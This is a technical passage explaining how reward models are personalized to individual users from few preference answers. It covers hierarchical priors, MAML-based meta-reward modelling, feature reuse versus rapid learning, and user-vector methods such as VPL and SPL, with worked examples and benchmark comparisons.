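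Signed weights make the individual base functions hard to interpret. If a user has weights 3 and 1 on two functions v₁ and v₂, replacing the functions with v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, and the weights with 2 and 1, gives exactly the same reward for every response. Infinitely many such replacements exist, so the data can determine each user's complete reward function but not which set of base functions is the true one. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the main directions in their simulated data, which produced names such as "Informal vs. Formal". When the weights are unconstrained, labels like these describe one convenient choice of base functions.

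| Method | What the weights mix | Allowed weights | Penalty on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Prototype ideal points | At least 0, sum to 1 | None |
| LoRe | Functions of a frozen embedding | At least 0, sum to 1 | None |
| PReF | Outputs of a trained network | Any real number | Pulls each user towards zero |
| Reward Basis Decomposition (Eldagla and colleagues) | Functions of a frozen embedding | Any real number | Pulls each user towards the population |

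### A population part and a personal part

The last column of the table matters most for someone who has given few answers. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. During training they add a penalty to the loss:

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × (the average over users of ‖V δ_u‖²)

A larger λ_δ means that more evidence is needed before a user's predictions move away from the shared ones. A new user with no answers has a deviation δ_u of zero and gets the shared model's predictions. Researchers can measure what the personal part adds by setting every δ_u to zero and comparing the accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from it on the real data they tried.

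This squared penalty is equivalent to assuming that the deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero. The resulting model, called hierarchical Bayes, has two levels: a population and the individuals who vary around it. Data from many people determine the population level, which is the starting assumption, or prior, about each individual.

PReF also has a squared penalty, but it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards the average user. If a new user has given no answers, all their weights are zero and the model predicts 50% for every pair. This may help explain PReF's results when Lee and colleagues re-ran the earlier methods on PersonalLLM's simulated users with the most varied tastes. For seen users, who had 45 training pairs each, PReF reached 94.4% against 90.3% for the pooled model. For unseen users, who had nine each, it reached 81.1% against 90.5%. LoRe and PAL also fell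 below the pooled model on unseen users, by one to two points.

### How much five answers should count

The two-level model gives a rule for how far to trust a new user's own answers. Suppose there is one base function, which scores brevity, and the shorter response in each pair scores one point higher. A user then picks the shorter response with probability σ(w), where w is her weight on that function. Suppose also that w has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 among earlier users. A user with the mean weight picks the shorter response 62% of the time.

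A choice made with probability p carries an amount of information p(1 − p) about w. This is at most 0.25, when p is one half. Information is the inverse of variance, so the prior carries 1/0.25 = 4 units, as much as at least 16 answers. The best estimate of w is approximately a weighted average of the population's value and the value that fits the newcomer's answers alone. After n answers, the weight on her own answers is at most:

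(n × 0.25) / (n × 0.25 + 4) = n / (n + 16)

Five answers therefore count for 24%, 16 for half and 50 for 76%.

Suppose a new user picks the shorter response in one of five pairs. Her answers alone give an estimate of w = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The combined estimate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × (−1.39) = 0.05, which lowers the predicted probability that she picks the shorter response next time from 62% to 51%. If she continues at the same rate, then after 20 pairs in total the estimate falls to −0.55 and the probability to 37%.

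The variance among earlier users matters as much as the number of answers. If the variance were 0.04 instead of 0.25, the prior would carry as much weight as 100 answers, and five answers would get less than 5% of the total weight.

Researchers can estimate this variance from data on seen users. The weights fitted to each person separately vary partly because people differ and partly because each fit is noisy. Subtracting the average noise from the total variance leaves an estimate of the real differences, and if the result is negative, the estimate is set to zero and everyone gets the population's value. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this procedure to 1,394 PRISM participants. He did not model their tastes, only how they used the rating slider: some people give high marks to everything, and some hardly move from the middle. For each participant he fitted a line that converts a reward model's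 score into that person's rating. The typical error (root mean square, on a scale of about 100 points) was:

- 25.52 with one line for everyone
- 23.73 with a separate line for each person
- 23.33 with each person's line pulled towards the population's

Most of the improvement came from fitting a separate line for each participant. Pulling those lines towards the population added less, though it beat the separate lines for 77.3% of participants. The correction does not change held-out accuracy, which stays at 68.3%, because a rising line never changes which of two responses scores higher. Raj also tested whether facts about the participants could replace their own ratings. Of six, including age, region and education, only gender showed a relationship that survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's baseline ratings.

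A single estimate of a user's weights doesn't show how uncertain it is. A user who has given three answers can end up with the same weights as one who has given nineteen, although the model should be much less sure about the first. Lee and colleagues therefore represent each user as a mean and a variance. Their method, Variational Reward Factorization, converts each answer into a separate estimate with its own variance, averages these estimates, counting the precise ones more heavily, and sets the user's weights by comparing the result with shared reference points. Among the PersonalLLM users described above, its accuracy was 95.6% for seen users and 95.1% for unseen ones. Cai and colleagues keep the plain weighted sum and use meta-learning to choose every user's starting weights.

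### An early model of moral judgements

Researchers used the two-level approach to predict people's values before they applied it to language models. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2018) used data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows each visitor 13 dilemmas about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car's brakes have failed and it must either stay on course or swerve, with different deaths in each case.

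They describe each outcome by how many of each of twenty character types survive, such as elderly men or female doctors, along with facts such as whether a pedestrian was crossing on a red light. A fixed table converts the counts into 18 abstract features, such as "young", "female" and "doctor". A respondent's weights on these features give each outcome a value, and the probability of choosing to swerve is σ of the difference between the two values. This has the same form as the formula for r_u, except that the researchers wrote V by hand.

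Each person's 18 weights come from a bell curve centred on the group's average, which also includes how the weights tend to vary together. Kim and colleagues give the example that a culture that values infants highly should also value pregnant women highly. If two weights vary equally across people and have a correlation of 0.8, then evidence that raises the estimate of the first by 0.5 raises the estimate of the second by 0.4, even if the person has never faced a dilemma that involves the second.

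To test the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to eight judgements from each respondent and predicted the other five. Eight answers can't determine 18 weights, so the group level has to supply most of the information. They compared the model with two versions that gave everyone the same weights, and with one that fitted each person separately. The two-level model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew from 4 to 128 respondents. The separately fitted model did not, because one person's answers had no effect on another's weights. They report that adding individual weights and adding the group level both improved predictions.

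Response times gave some independent support. The 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas for which the model's prediction was close to 50%, although the model had not used response times.

The setting was unusually favourable because every dilemma combined the same few characters, which let the researchers list in advance everything that might matter. Nobody has such a list for open-ended conversation, so PAL, PReF and LoRe learn their shared functions from data.

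### Overfitting the shared functions

Learned reward functions can also overfit. Eldagla and colleagues re-ran LoRe on 200 Community Alignment users after correcting the formatting error in its published code. LoRe picked the preferred response in 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of the test pairs. The pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings scored 64% with no further training, so fitting LoRe made the predictions worse.

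With eight base functions, each user has only eight weights, too few to explain this. But the shared table V has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, more than enough to memorise the roughly 27,000 training pairs from the 200 users. Consistent with this explanation, LoRe almost matched the pretrained model with one function and fell about three points below it with five or more.

Eldagla and colleagues' own method also had the same number of base functions and free weights, yet it reached 72.5% on the training pairs and 67% on the test pairs. It differs from LoRe in several ways, including its signed weights, but they attribute the gap to the penalties, which limit the size of both the shared and personal parts.

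If the shared reward functions have only memorised earlier users' choices, a new user is worse off than if her weights were poorly estimated. More answers from her can correct the weights, but the reward functions are fixed by the time she arrives, and any mix of them still describes earlier users' choices on pairs she will never see.

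## Learning a starting point that adapts in a few steps

LoRe first fits its shared reward functions to the seen users, then uses them to fit new users. Its training doesn't measure how well those functions work for a user who has given only five answers. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), introduced by Finn and colleagues, trains for this directly by scoring a shared starting point on how well the model performs after adapting to each user.

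### One round of MAML

MAML needs a model with parameters θ and a loss, which here is the Bradley–Terry loss. It works with any model that gradient descent can train, hence "model-agnostic". The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a few users and divide each one's answers into a support set and a query set.
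2. For each user u, take a gradient step on the support set from the shared starting point. This is the inner update: θ_u = θ − α ∇L(θ, support set).
3. Compute the loss of the adapted parameters θ_u on the query set.
4. Add up the query losses and move the starting point to reduce the total. This is the outer update: θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ_u L(θ_u, query set), where ∇ refers to the starting point θ and not to θ_u.

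The numbers α and β are step sizes. After each round, the algorithm discards every θ_u and keeps only θ. When a real newcomer arrives, the system runs step 2 on her answers and uses the result to predict her preferences.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores every response on two base functions, detail and warmth, and starts with weights (1, 0), so it initially predicts that a new user wants detail and doesn't care about warmth. In her one support pair, the user picks a response that scores 1 point lower on detail than the other and 2 points higher on warmth, a difference of (−1, 2). The reward gap is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −1, so the model gives her choice a probability of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27.

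For a single pair with difference d, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is −(1 − p)d, where p is the probability of the choice the user made. Surprising choices therefore move the weights furthest. Here the gradient is −0.731 × (−1, 2) = (0.731, −1.462). With a step size of 0.5, the inner update is:

θ_u = (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.731, −1.462) = (0.634, 0.731)

The reward gap on the same pair is now −0.634 + 2 × 0.731 = 0.828, and the predicted chance of her choice has risen from 0.27 to 0.70.

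Her query pair tests whether adapting helps with a choice the model has not seen. She again picks the warmer, less detailed response, with a difference of (−0.5, 0.5). The starting weights give this choice a probability of 0.38, and the adapted weights give it 0.51, so the loss falls from 0.97 to 0.67. The gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights is −0.488 × (−0.5, 0.5) = (0.244, −0.244).

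That gradient is with respect to θ_u, but the outer update uses the gradient with respect to the starting point θ, which is (0.172, −0.100) for reasons explained below. With β = 0.1, the starting weights move from (1, 0) to (0.983, 0.010), slightly towards warmth.

Users who like detail pull the starting weights the other way. If tastes are balanced, these pulls cancel and θ settles near the average user, much as a pooled model would. When the outer loop also trains the base functions, it can change how far the inner step moves predictions. Suppose it doubles both functions and halves the starting weights. Every starting prediction stays the same, so the pooled loss does not change. But the inner step now shifts the reward gap on the query pair by 2.19 instead of 0.55, four times as far. If seen users' later answers tend to agree with their first ones, MAML, unlike pooled training, favours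 functions of this kind.

### The second derivative and the first-order shortcut

Moving the starting point affects the adapted weights in two ways. It carries them along, and it also changes the inner step, because the user's support answers become more or less surprising. The chain rule accounts for both:

outer gradient = (I − αH) g

Here g is the query gradient at the adapted weights, I is the identity matrix, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at θ. For one preference pair, H = p(1 − p) d dᵀ, so it affects only the direction d. In the example, the part of g along d = (−1, 2) is multiplied by 1 − 0.5 × 0.197 × 5 = 0.51, where 5 is the squared length of d. The part at right angles to d does not change. This changes (0.244, −0.244) to (0.172, −0.100). The part along d shrinks because a starting point that already leaned towards her choice would take a smaller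 inner step, and so would lose about half of its head start.

Computing this term requires a gradient through a gradient, which takes an extra pass through the network. The first-order shortcut drops αH and uses (0.244, −0.244) unchanged, which moves the starting weights to (0.976, 0.024). Finn and colleagues tested the shortcut on MiniImagenet, a test of recognising images from a few examples. With one example per class, accuracy was 48.07% with the shortcut and 48.70% without it. With five examples, it was 63.15% with the shortcut and 63.11% without it. The shortcut made the network computation about a third faster. They suggest that it barely changes accuracy because networks like theirs are almost linear over short distances.

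The loss in a preference model is itself curved, so the size of the missing term depends largely on α. With a step size of 0.01 in the example, the factor would be 0.99 instead of 0.51, and the shortcut would be almost exact. The shortcut saves little with two user weights, because H has only four entries, and its savings matter most when the inner loop changes a large network.

Reptile, which Nichol and Schulman proposed in 2018, needs no query set. It takes several inner steps on a user's answers, then moves the starting point θ part of the way towards the resulting parameters θ_u. With only one inner step, this is pooled training, because θ_u − θ then points along the negative gradient of the support loss.

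### The starting point as a prior

The previous section's two-level model assumed that individuals vary around a population average and pulled each newcomer's weights towards it. MAML can be understood in the same way. The inner update θ − αg, where g is now the support gradient, is exactly the value of w that minimises:

g · (w − θ) + ‖w − θ‖² / (2α)

The first part is a linear approximation of the support loss. The second is the penalty that comes from assuming the user's weights are normally distributed with mean θ and variance α. θ is then the population average, which the outer loop estimates from seen users, and α represents how much users vary around it. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant et al., 2018) developed this interpretation. Taking more inner steps weakens the pull towards θ.

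The earlier example had a population with a mean brevity weight of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and a newcomer who picked the shorter response in one of five pairs. The weighted average estimated her weight at 0.05. One gradient step of size 0.25 on the summed loss, starting from the population mean, gives −0.03, which leads to almost the same prediction. The two-level model estimates the variance from data, but a MAML developer usually sets the step size by hand.

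### Meta Reward Modeling

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), by Cai and colleagues, applies MAML to the weighted sum of base reward functions. It uses embeddings from Skywork-Reward, an openly available pretrained reward model, and only two base functions. The inner loop takes one step and changes only the user's two weights. The outer loop updates the starting weights and both base functions, using two users at a time.

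MRM also gives extra weight to users whose query loss stays high after adaptation. Cai and colleagues replace the plain sum of query losses with:

Σ_u σ((L_u − τ) / γ) × L_u

L_u is user u's query loss, τ is a threshold that half the losses in the batch exceed, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. If two users have losses of 0.8 and 0.6 and τ is the midpoint, 0.7, the default γ of 0.5 gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.45, a mild emphasis on the harder user. With γ = 0.05, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Accuracy was poor when γ was very small and peaked at around γ = 0.5. Concentrating on the hardest tenth of users instead of the hardest half lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-served users. A high loss can come from unusual tastes, which are worth learning, or just from inconsistent choices.

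On unseen PRISM users, MRM reached 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model on the same embeddings. MRM reached 65.2% with a newer version of Skywork-Reward, but there is no pooled result on those embeddings, so the fair estimate of its gain is the 0.7 points from the first comparison. Cai and colleagues mark only the results with the newer version as significantly better than the best competing method, so part of that advantage may come from the embeddings. Training a pooled model on PRISM's preference pairs added much more, 4.7 points over Skywork-Reward without that training.

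The ablations, which remove one part of MRM at a time, show where the 0.7 points come from. All of these figures are for unseen PRISM users:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full MRM | 64.9% |
| Without the extra weight on hard users | 64.5% |
| Pooled model, no adaptation | 64.2% |
| One network that adapts as a whole, no base functions | 63.8% |
| Each user's weights trained separately, no meta-learning | 63.1% |

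Without the extra weight on hard users, MRM's lead over the pooled model shrank to 0.3 points. The standard deviation across the 20 random divisions of users was about 0.6 for both. The two lowest-scoring versions did worse than the pooled model, so on these data adapting poorly was worse than not adapting. Using two base functions instead of one helped slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. For the worst-served tenth of users, accuracy was 37.9% with the extra weight and 37.2% without it, though scores for such an extreme group are partly noise.

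### Results from a second team

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared MRM with their own method, using the newer Skywork-Reward embeddings for both MRM and the pooled model. The table shows accuracy on unseen users from their results and those of Cai and colleagues.

| Data | Experiment by | Skywork-Reward alone | Pooled model | MRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 59.5% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
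| Reddit TLDR | Cai and colleagues | 62.6% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Reddit TLDR | Xu and colleagues | 64.6% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Xu and colleagues | 76.9% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| HelpSteer2, simulated users | Xu and colleagues | 67.4% | 63.2% | 70.9% |
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | Xu and colleagues | 82.4% | 89.0% | 92.0% |

On Chatbot Arena, which holds real people's votes between chatbot answers, MRM scored slightly below the pooled model with 12 labelled pairs per unseen user. On Reddit TLDR, MRM's lead over the pooled model grew from 1.2 points in the original experiment to 5.5 in the second, but MRM's accuracy hardly changed. The pooled model's accuracy fell by 3.5 points despite better embeddings, and was no higher than that of Skywork-Reward without further training. The pooled model's accuracy also had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. The larger lead therefore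 mostly reflects a weak pooled model, and the same is probably true on HelpSteer2, where training the pooled model made it worse.

LoRe, which uses no meta-learning, beat MRM on PersonalLLM (94.0%) and Chatbot Arena (78.4%) but lost to it on Reddit TLDR (68.4%) and HelpSteer2 (70.1%). Across these experiments, meta-learning changed accuracy for real users by about −1 to +1 points when the pooled model was well trained.

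### How far MRM's single step goes

Part of MRM's lead over the pooled model may come from something other than adapting to individuals. Both of its loops use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step there is only one gradient, so Adam divides it by its own size, and each weight moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, however large the gradient was. The evaluation command on *Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)*, the download page for the trained PRISM model, sets one inner step and a learning rate of 0.001.

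The example code from Cai and colleagues creates a new optimiser for each user. In one step, each of an unseen user's two weights can therefore only move up or down by 0.001, which gives four possible results. The weights move the same distance whether the user gave three answers or thirty.

How much this matters depends on the scale of the base functions. If two responses differ by 1 point on each function, the step changes the reward gap by at most 0.002, which moves a predicted probability from 50% to at most 50.05%. If they differ by 100 points, the gap can change by 0.2 and the probability can reach 55%. The outer loop could learn base functions with a scale that large, for the reason given in the worked example. Cai and colleagues report that accuracy for unseen users rose steadily with the number of examples, so the adaptation has some effect.

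Their ablations don't include a test of the starting weights on unseen users without adaptation, which would measure that effect directly. Another check would be to adapt each person's model to another person's answers, the control that Byrne and colleagues used for their written instruction. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would come from a better shared model.

A step this small also makes the first-order approximation nearly exact. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient, and a small shift in the starting weights rarely changes a sign, so the second-derivative term is close to zero.

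### Fast adaptation or good features

MRM adapts only two weights, whereas the original MAML adapts the whole network. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, examined whether the whole network needs to change. They compared two explanations of how MAML works. Under rapid learning, a few steps from the starting point greatly change how the network represents its inputs. Under feature reuse, the starting point already contains representations that suit every task, and the inner loop only adjusts how the final layer uses them. Finn and colleagues had allowed for both in 2017. They described MAML as making the loss sensitive to small changes in the parameters, but also noted that adjusting mainly the top layer might be enough.

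Raghu and colleagues took networks that MAML had trained on MiniImagenet and let the inner loop change only the last layer. Accuracy with one example per class fell only from 46.9% to 46.3%, and with five examples from 63.1% to 61.0%. They also measured how similar each layer's representations were before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was above 0.9 for the lower layers and below 0.5 for the last.

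They then trained a simpler method, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the last layer in training as well as at test time. It scored 46.7% and 61.5%, close to full MAML, and adapted 4.1 times as fast. They also removed the last layer at test time and classified each new image by its similarity to the support examples, which scored 48.0% and 62.2%. Good representations therefore accounted for nearly all of the performance on these benchmarks.

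Those representations still depended on adapting to each task during training. Raghu and colleagues trained the same network on all tasks at once, without any inner loop or task-specific last layer. Its representations reached 26.5% accuracy with one example per class, compared with 32.9% for a network with random, untrained weights. In these benchmarks, the same output can stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in another, so joint training gives the network contradictory labels.

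Finn and colleagues had seen something similar with sine waves. A network trained on many waves at once could not fit a new one from five points, but a MAML network could fit the whole wave even when all five points lay in one half of the input range.

Ana and Ben disagree about the one-liner and the essay, but real users agree on most pairs. That agreement may explain why a pooled model compares so much better with meta-learning on PRISM than on image benchmarks. In preference data the output always means "preferred", so the last layer has no arbitrary labels to rearrange, and adapting it helps only if the person's taste differs from the average.

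*Meta-ticket* (2022) reviews the debate over feature reuse and concludes that it may not be the best way to generalise to unfamiliar tasks. It points to BOIL, whose inner loop changes every layer except the last, the opposite of ANIL. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks came from a different dataset than the training tasks. In preference learning, the equivalent of an unfamiliar task is a new user who differs from others in a way that no seen user did. No mixture of the existing base functions describes her, so adapting only the weights can't help, but a method that can change the functions might.

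### Adapting more than two weights

*Using Context Is Not Enough* tests a method that adapts far more parameters. Its reward model is a small language model, and the inner loop changes one matrix, W, inside every sixth layer. For each of a user's pairs, the update is:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the layer's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses, v is a direction linked to high reward, and η is a step size of 0.5. The update raises the scores of later responses that resemble those the user preferred and lowers the scores of those that resemble rejected ones. The formula gives the update directly, so the system adapts without the backward pass normally used to compute gradients. Scoring responses this way took between a tenth and a sixth as long as fine-tuning a model for each user.

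Unlike a Bradley–Terry gradient step, this update moves the matrix equally far whether the starting model considered the answer nearly certain or very unlikely. The paper proves, for a single layer, that reversing every label a user gave exactly reverses the change this update makes to the predicted gap. The gradient step lacks this symmetry. In the worked example, it would move the weights by 0.366 × (−1, 2) for her actual answer, but by only 0.134 × (1, −2) if she had chosen the other response, as the model expected.

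On UF-P-2, whose two kinds of simulated user disagree on every pair, this method reached 75.4%, compared with 69.6% for MRM and 49.9% for the pooled model. On UF-P-4, it reached 64.0%, compared with 59.4% for MRM and 58.4% for the pooled model. Adapting more parameters thus helped when users differed sharply. Among real PRISM users, however, Cai and colleagues found that the network that adapted as a whole did worse than the two-weight model. The two papers use different base models and methods, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a few noisy answers from people who mostly agree may not be enough to fit more than a few parameters.

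Results on the same benchmark can also differ widely between papers. The pooled model scores 48.8% on PersonalLLM in *Using Context Is Not Enough* but 89.0% in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so only comparisons within one paper are meaningful.

Lin and colleagues treat each language as a task and update all of the reward model's parameters. This is easier to justify with a hundred preference pairs from a language than with a few from one person.

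### Step size and number of steps

If the inner step is too small, the newcomer's model stays close to the average user's, and if it is too large, the model fits the noise in her answers. The right size also depends on how many answers there are and on whether the loss adds them up or averages them. For the newcomer who picks the shorter response one time in five, a step of 0.25 on the summed loss gave a sensible estimate of −0.03 after five answers. If she gives 50 answers at the same rate, the gradient is ten times as large, and a single step takes her weight to −4.78. The model then predicts that she picks the shorter response less than 1% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

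Averaging the loss prevents this overshoot but makes the step too small when a user gives many answers. A step of 1.25 on the averaged loss gives the same −0.03 after five answers, but it still gives −0.03 after 50, when the two-level model's weighted average would be −0.93. Adam's first step has the same problem, since its length doesn't depend on the evidence. A developer who expects users to give different numbers of answers therefore needs an averaged loss with a step size that grows with the support set, several smaller steps, or the two-level model itself.

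A large inner step can also reverse the outer gradient. In the worked example, the factor 1 − αp(1 − p)‖d‖² falls below zero once α exceeds about 1.02. Starting closer to the user's taste would then leave the model further from it after adaptation, because the inner step would shrink by more than the initial gain. The first-order shortcut leaves out this effect, so it still moves the starting point towards her taste.

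More steps let the model move further from its starting point. Finn and colleagues trained their sine-wave model for a single inner step, but it kept improving with more steps at test time and did not overfit to the few points. In *Meta-Learning for Cold-Start Personalization in Prompt-Tuned LLMs*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make recommendations for new users, adapting only a short learned prefix added to the model's input. The right item was among the top ten suggestions in 70.2% of cases with one step and 74.8% with three, after which the rate levelled off. They also claim, without showing the evidence, that the method would prevent $28 billion in bank bailouts a year, so their numbers deserve little weight.

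### How many answers the inner loop needs

A gradient from a few answers can point in the wrong direction, so that adapting makes the model worse. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) measured this for simulated agents that learn to reach a goal. After meta-training on six goals with the first-order variant, the starting policy earned an average return of 1.53 on three unfamiliar goals, compared with 0.27 for a random policy. One inner step from 200 attempts raised this to 1.94, but a step from 20 attempts was too noisy to help. After 100 attempts the return was 1.52, no better than before adaptation. An agent that learned from scratch needed roughly 2,000 attempts to match the unadapted starting policy. Most of the benefit therefore came from the shared starting point, and adaptation helped only with plenty of data. An attempt at reaching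 a goal carries a different amount of information than a preference pair, so these results can't be used to estimate how many answers a person must give.

The outer loop also needs enough people. Byrne and colleagues chose their best shared instruction by its score on 30 validation users. On the news-sorting task, these scores were about 9 points higher than those on the test users, and the instructions that did best in validation did not reliably do best on the test users. Reddit TLDR has even fewer seen users, only 20. The published MRM scripts measure test accuracy at intervals during training, and Cai and colleagues chose the number of training rounds on held-out data. If those held-out data were the test data, the reported accuracy would be slightly too high, because the number of rounds would have been chosen to suit them.

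Xu and colleagues supplement a small support set with responses that nobody has judged. For each user, their method learns how a response's score relates to the chance that the user would have preferred it. It then labels responses from a shared pool as liked or disliked when that chance is clearly high or low, skips the rest, and trains on these labels along with the user's real answers.

To do this, the model needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure. A model that scores the two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and those to another prompt 1 and 0, can get both comparisons right. But it scores the rejected response to the first prompt far above the preferred response to the second. The method adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

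The method reached 81.0% for unseen Chatbot Arena users, compared with 78.1% for the pooled model and 77.2% for MRM. On Reddit TLDR it reached 70.1%, only 0.3 points above MRM. The model generates the extra labels itself, so when it is wrong about a user's preferences, the labels contain the same error.

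## Reading a user's preferences from examples in the input

MAML changes a model's parameters for each new user. Researchers can instead keep the parameters fixed and put the user's answers, the support set, into the model's input with the new pair it has to judge. They first train a single model on many seen users to make predictions from such inputs. Singh and colleagues call this black-box meta-learning because the model has to learn an adaptation rule that the researchers don't specify.

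A small gradient step on a user's answers always raises the predicted probability of the choices she made. Giving a network the answers as input does not guarantee this. Training can produce a network whose output barely depends on the answers, which makes it effectively a pooled model. Much of the work since 2023 has tried to prevent this.

### Group Preference Optimization

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a small transformer to a language model. A transformer is the kind of network that language models are built from, in which each element of the input can draw on the others. The language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding x, and y is the score that a group gives the response. The transformer receives m responses with their scores and others without, and predicts the missing scores. Training maximises the following,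 averaged over groups:

Σ (i = m+1 to n) log p(y_i | x_1 … x_n, y_1 … y_m)

The number of examples, m, varies randomly during training, so the same network can handle one example or many. Zhao and colleagues removed the transformer's positional encoding so that the order of the examples doesn't affect the prediction. They also combined each embedding and its score into a single input element, which means a long response takes up no more of the input than a short one.

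The tests of GPO used opinion surveys, where y is the share of a group that chose an answer. After 15 or 20 example questions, GPO matched the answers of unseen American demographic groups 7.1% better than the next best method, and those of unseen countries 8.4% better. One rival method trained the whole language model to use the examples as text, which took about 4.7 times as long as training GPO. Without further training, the language models matched the groups worse with the examples in the prompt than with no examples.

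GPO also did best at predicting individuals' answers. Zhao and colleagues took 100 people from each of 15 surveys, used 12 of each person's 30 answers as examples, and predicted the other 18. They trained on 40% of the people and tested on the rest.

The seven methods compared with GPO did not include the simplest pooled one, which predicts that a new group will answer like the average training group. GPO's predictions for a question about climate change differed across six demographic groups, so it was not just returning an average. But without a comparison to that average, we don't know how much using a group's own answers improves the predictions.

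### Compressing the answers into a vector

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, compresses a user's answers into a list of numbers z, the user vector. An encoder network takes the user's labelled pairs and outputs a bell curve over possible values of z, which is wider when the answers leave more doubt. A decoder network takes a response and a value of z drawn from that curve, and outputs a score r(x, y, z). Training maximises, on average over users:

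log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) − β × KL(q(z | answers) ‖ N(0, I))

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, so the first term is the Bradley–Terry model with a user vector added. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's curve q is from a standard bell curve N(0, I) shared by all users. This penalty, weighted by β, reduces how far a few answers move q from the shared curve.

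Poddar and colleagues gave their model two to eight answers per user. On the simulated users of UF-P-2, a version built on GPT-2 reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for the pooled model. On UF-P-4 it reached 61.5%, compared with 53.5%.

Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL often fails through posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every user the same curve and the decoder scores responses without using z. They trained VPL on UF-P-4 with two sizes of Llama 3 and three values of β. In all six cases, no component of the user vector varied between users, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as the pooled model's.

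The penalty looks too weak to cause this. A component of z with mean 1 and variance 0.25 has a divergence of 0.82 nats, which becomes 0.0000025 when multiplied by the middle value of β, 3 × 10⁻⁶. Kim and Kim suggest two other causes. The first is that noisy answers make the user vector unreliable early in training. The second is that the decoder already has the full prompt and response, which is enough to fit the data fairly well without z. Once the decoder stops using z, only the penalty acts on the encoder, and even a tiny penalty pulls every user's curve to the standard one.

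To see what a working encoder does, they invented an opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's choices. In a run that worked, the mean of the curve, μ, changed sign and its variance stayed the same. In a collapsed run, neither changed. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains for the healthy pattern with an extra loss:

L_guide = ½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

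The subscript "swap" marks the opposite user, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and η sets the relative weight of the two parts. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If a user's mean is (2, 1) and the opposite user's is (−2, −1), the first part is 0. If both are (2, 1), it is 1. If both are zero, as in a collapsed model, it is 0.5, so moving from collapse to opposite means also lowers this part of the loss. SPL also lets the curve take more complicated shapes than a bell and adjusts how strongly z affects each score.

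On UF-P-4, SPL reached 61.6% with the smaller Llama model and 62.2% with the larger, four to five points above both VPL and the pooled model. On UF-P-2 it beat the pooled model by only about one point, 63.3% against 62.3%. VPL had not collapsed there, since 88% of its components varied between users, but it still reached only 62.4%. A user vector can therefore differ between people without helping to predict their choices. The pooled model's 62% also means that this version of UF-P-2 can't consist only of disagreements between equally common kinds of user, as Poddar and colleagues' version did, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

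### Averaging the answers

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a neural process, a network that learns to turn a set of observations into a prediction function. One network encodes each of the user's pairs, the model averages the results, and a second network turns the average into the user vector:

z = h₂( (1/N) × Σ h₁(y_j⁺, y_j⁻) )

The average works for any number of answers in any order. In training, Kobalczyk and colleagues used between 0 and 10 support pairs and 20 query pairs at a time. Because some support sets were empty, the model also learned what to predict for a user who has given no answers.

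They tested it on an artificial problem with numbers between 0 and 1 as options and two equally common kinds of user. Both kinds score numbers up to 0.5 by their size. Above 0.5, one kind prefers larger numbers and the other smaller ones. If the options are spread evenly, the two kinds disagree on half of all pairs, so a pooled model can reach 75% accuracy. One answer about a pair on which they disagree identifies the user's kind, and each answer has a 50% chance of being about such a pair. The best possible accuracy in the last column follows from this.

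| Answers from the user | Neural process | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | Above 99.9% |

The model matched the pooled one when given no answers, as it should. But even on this simple problem, it needed ten answers to do about as well as an ideal learner would with three. Averaging may be part of the reason, because it gives one decisive answer no more weight than several uninformative ones.

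### FSPO

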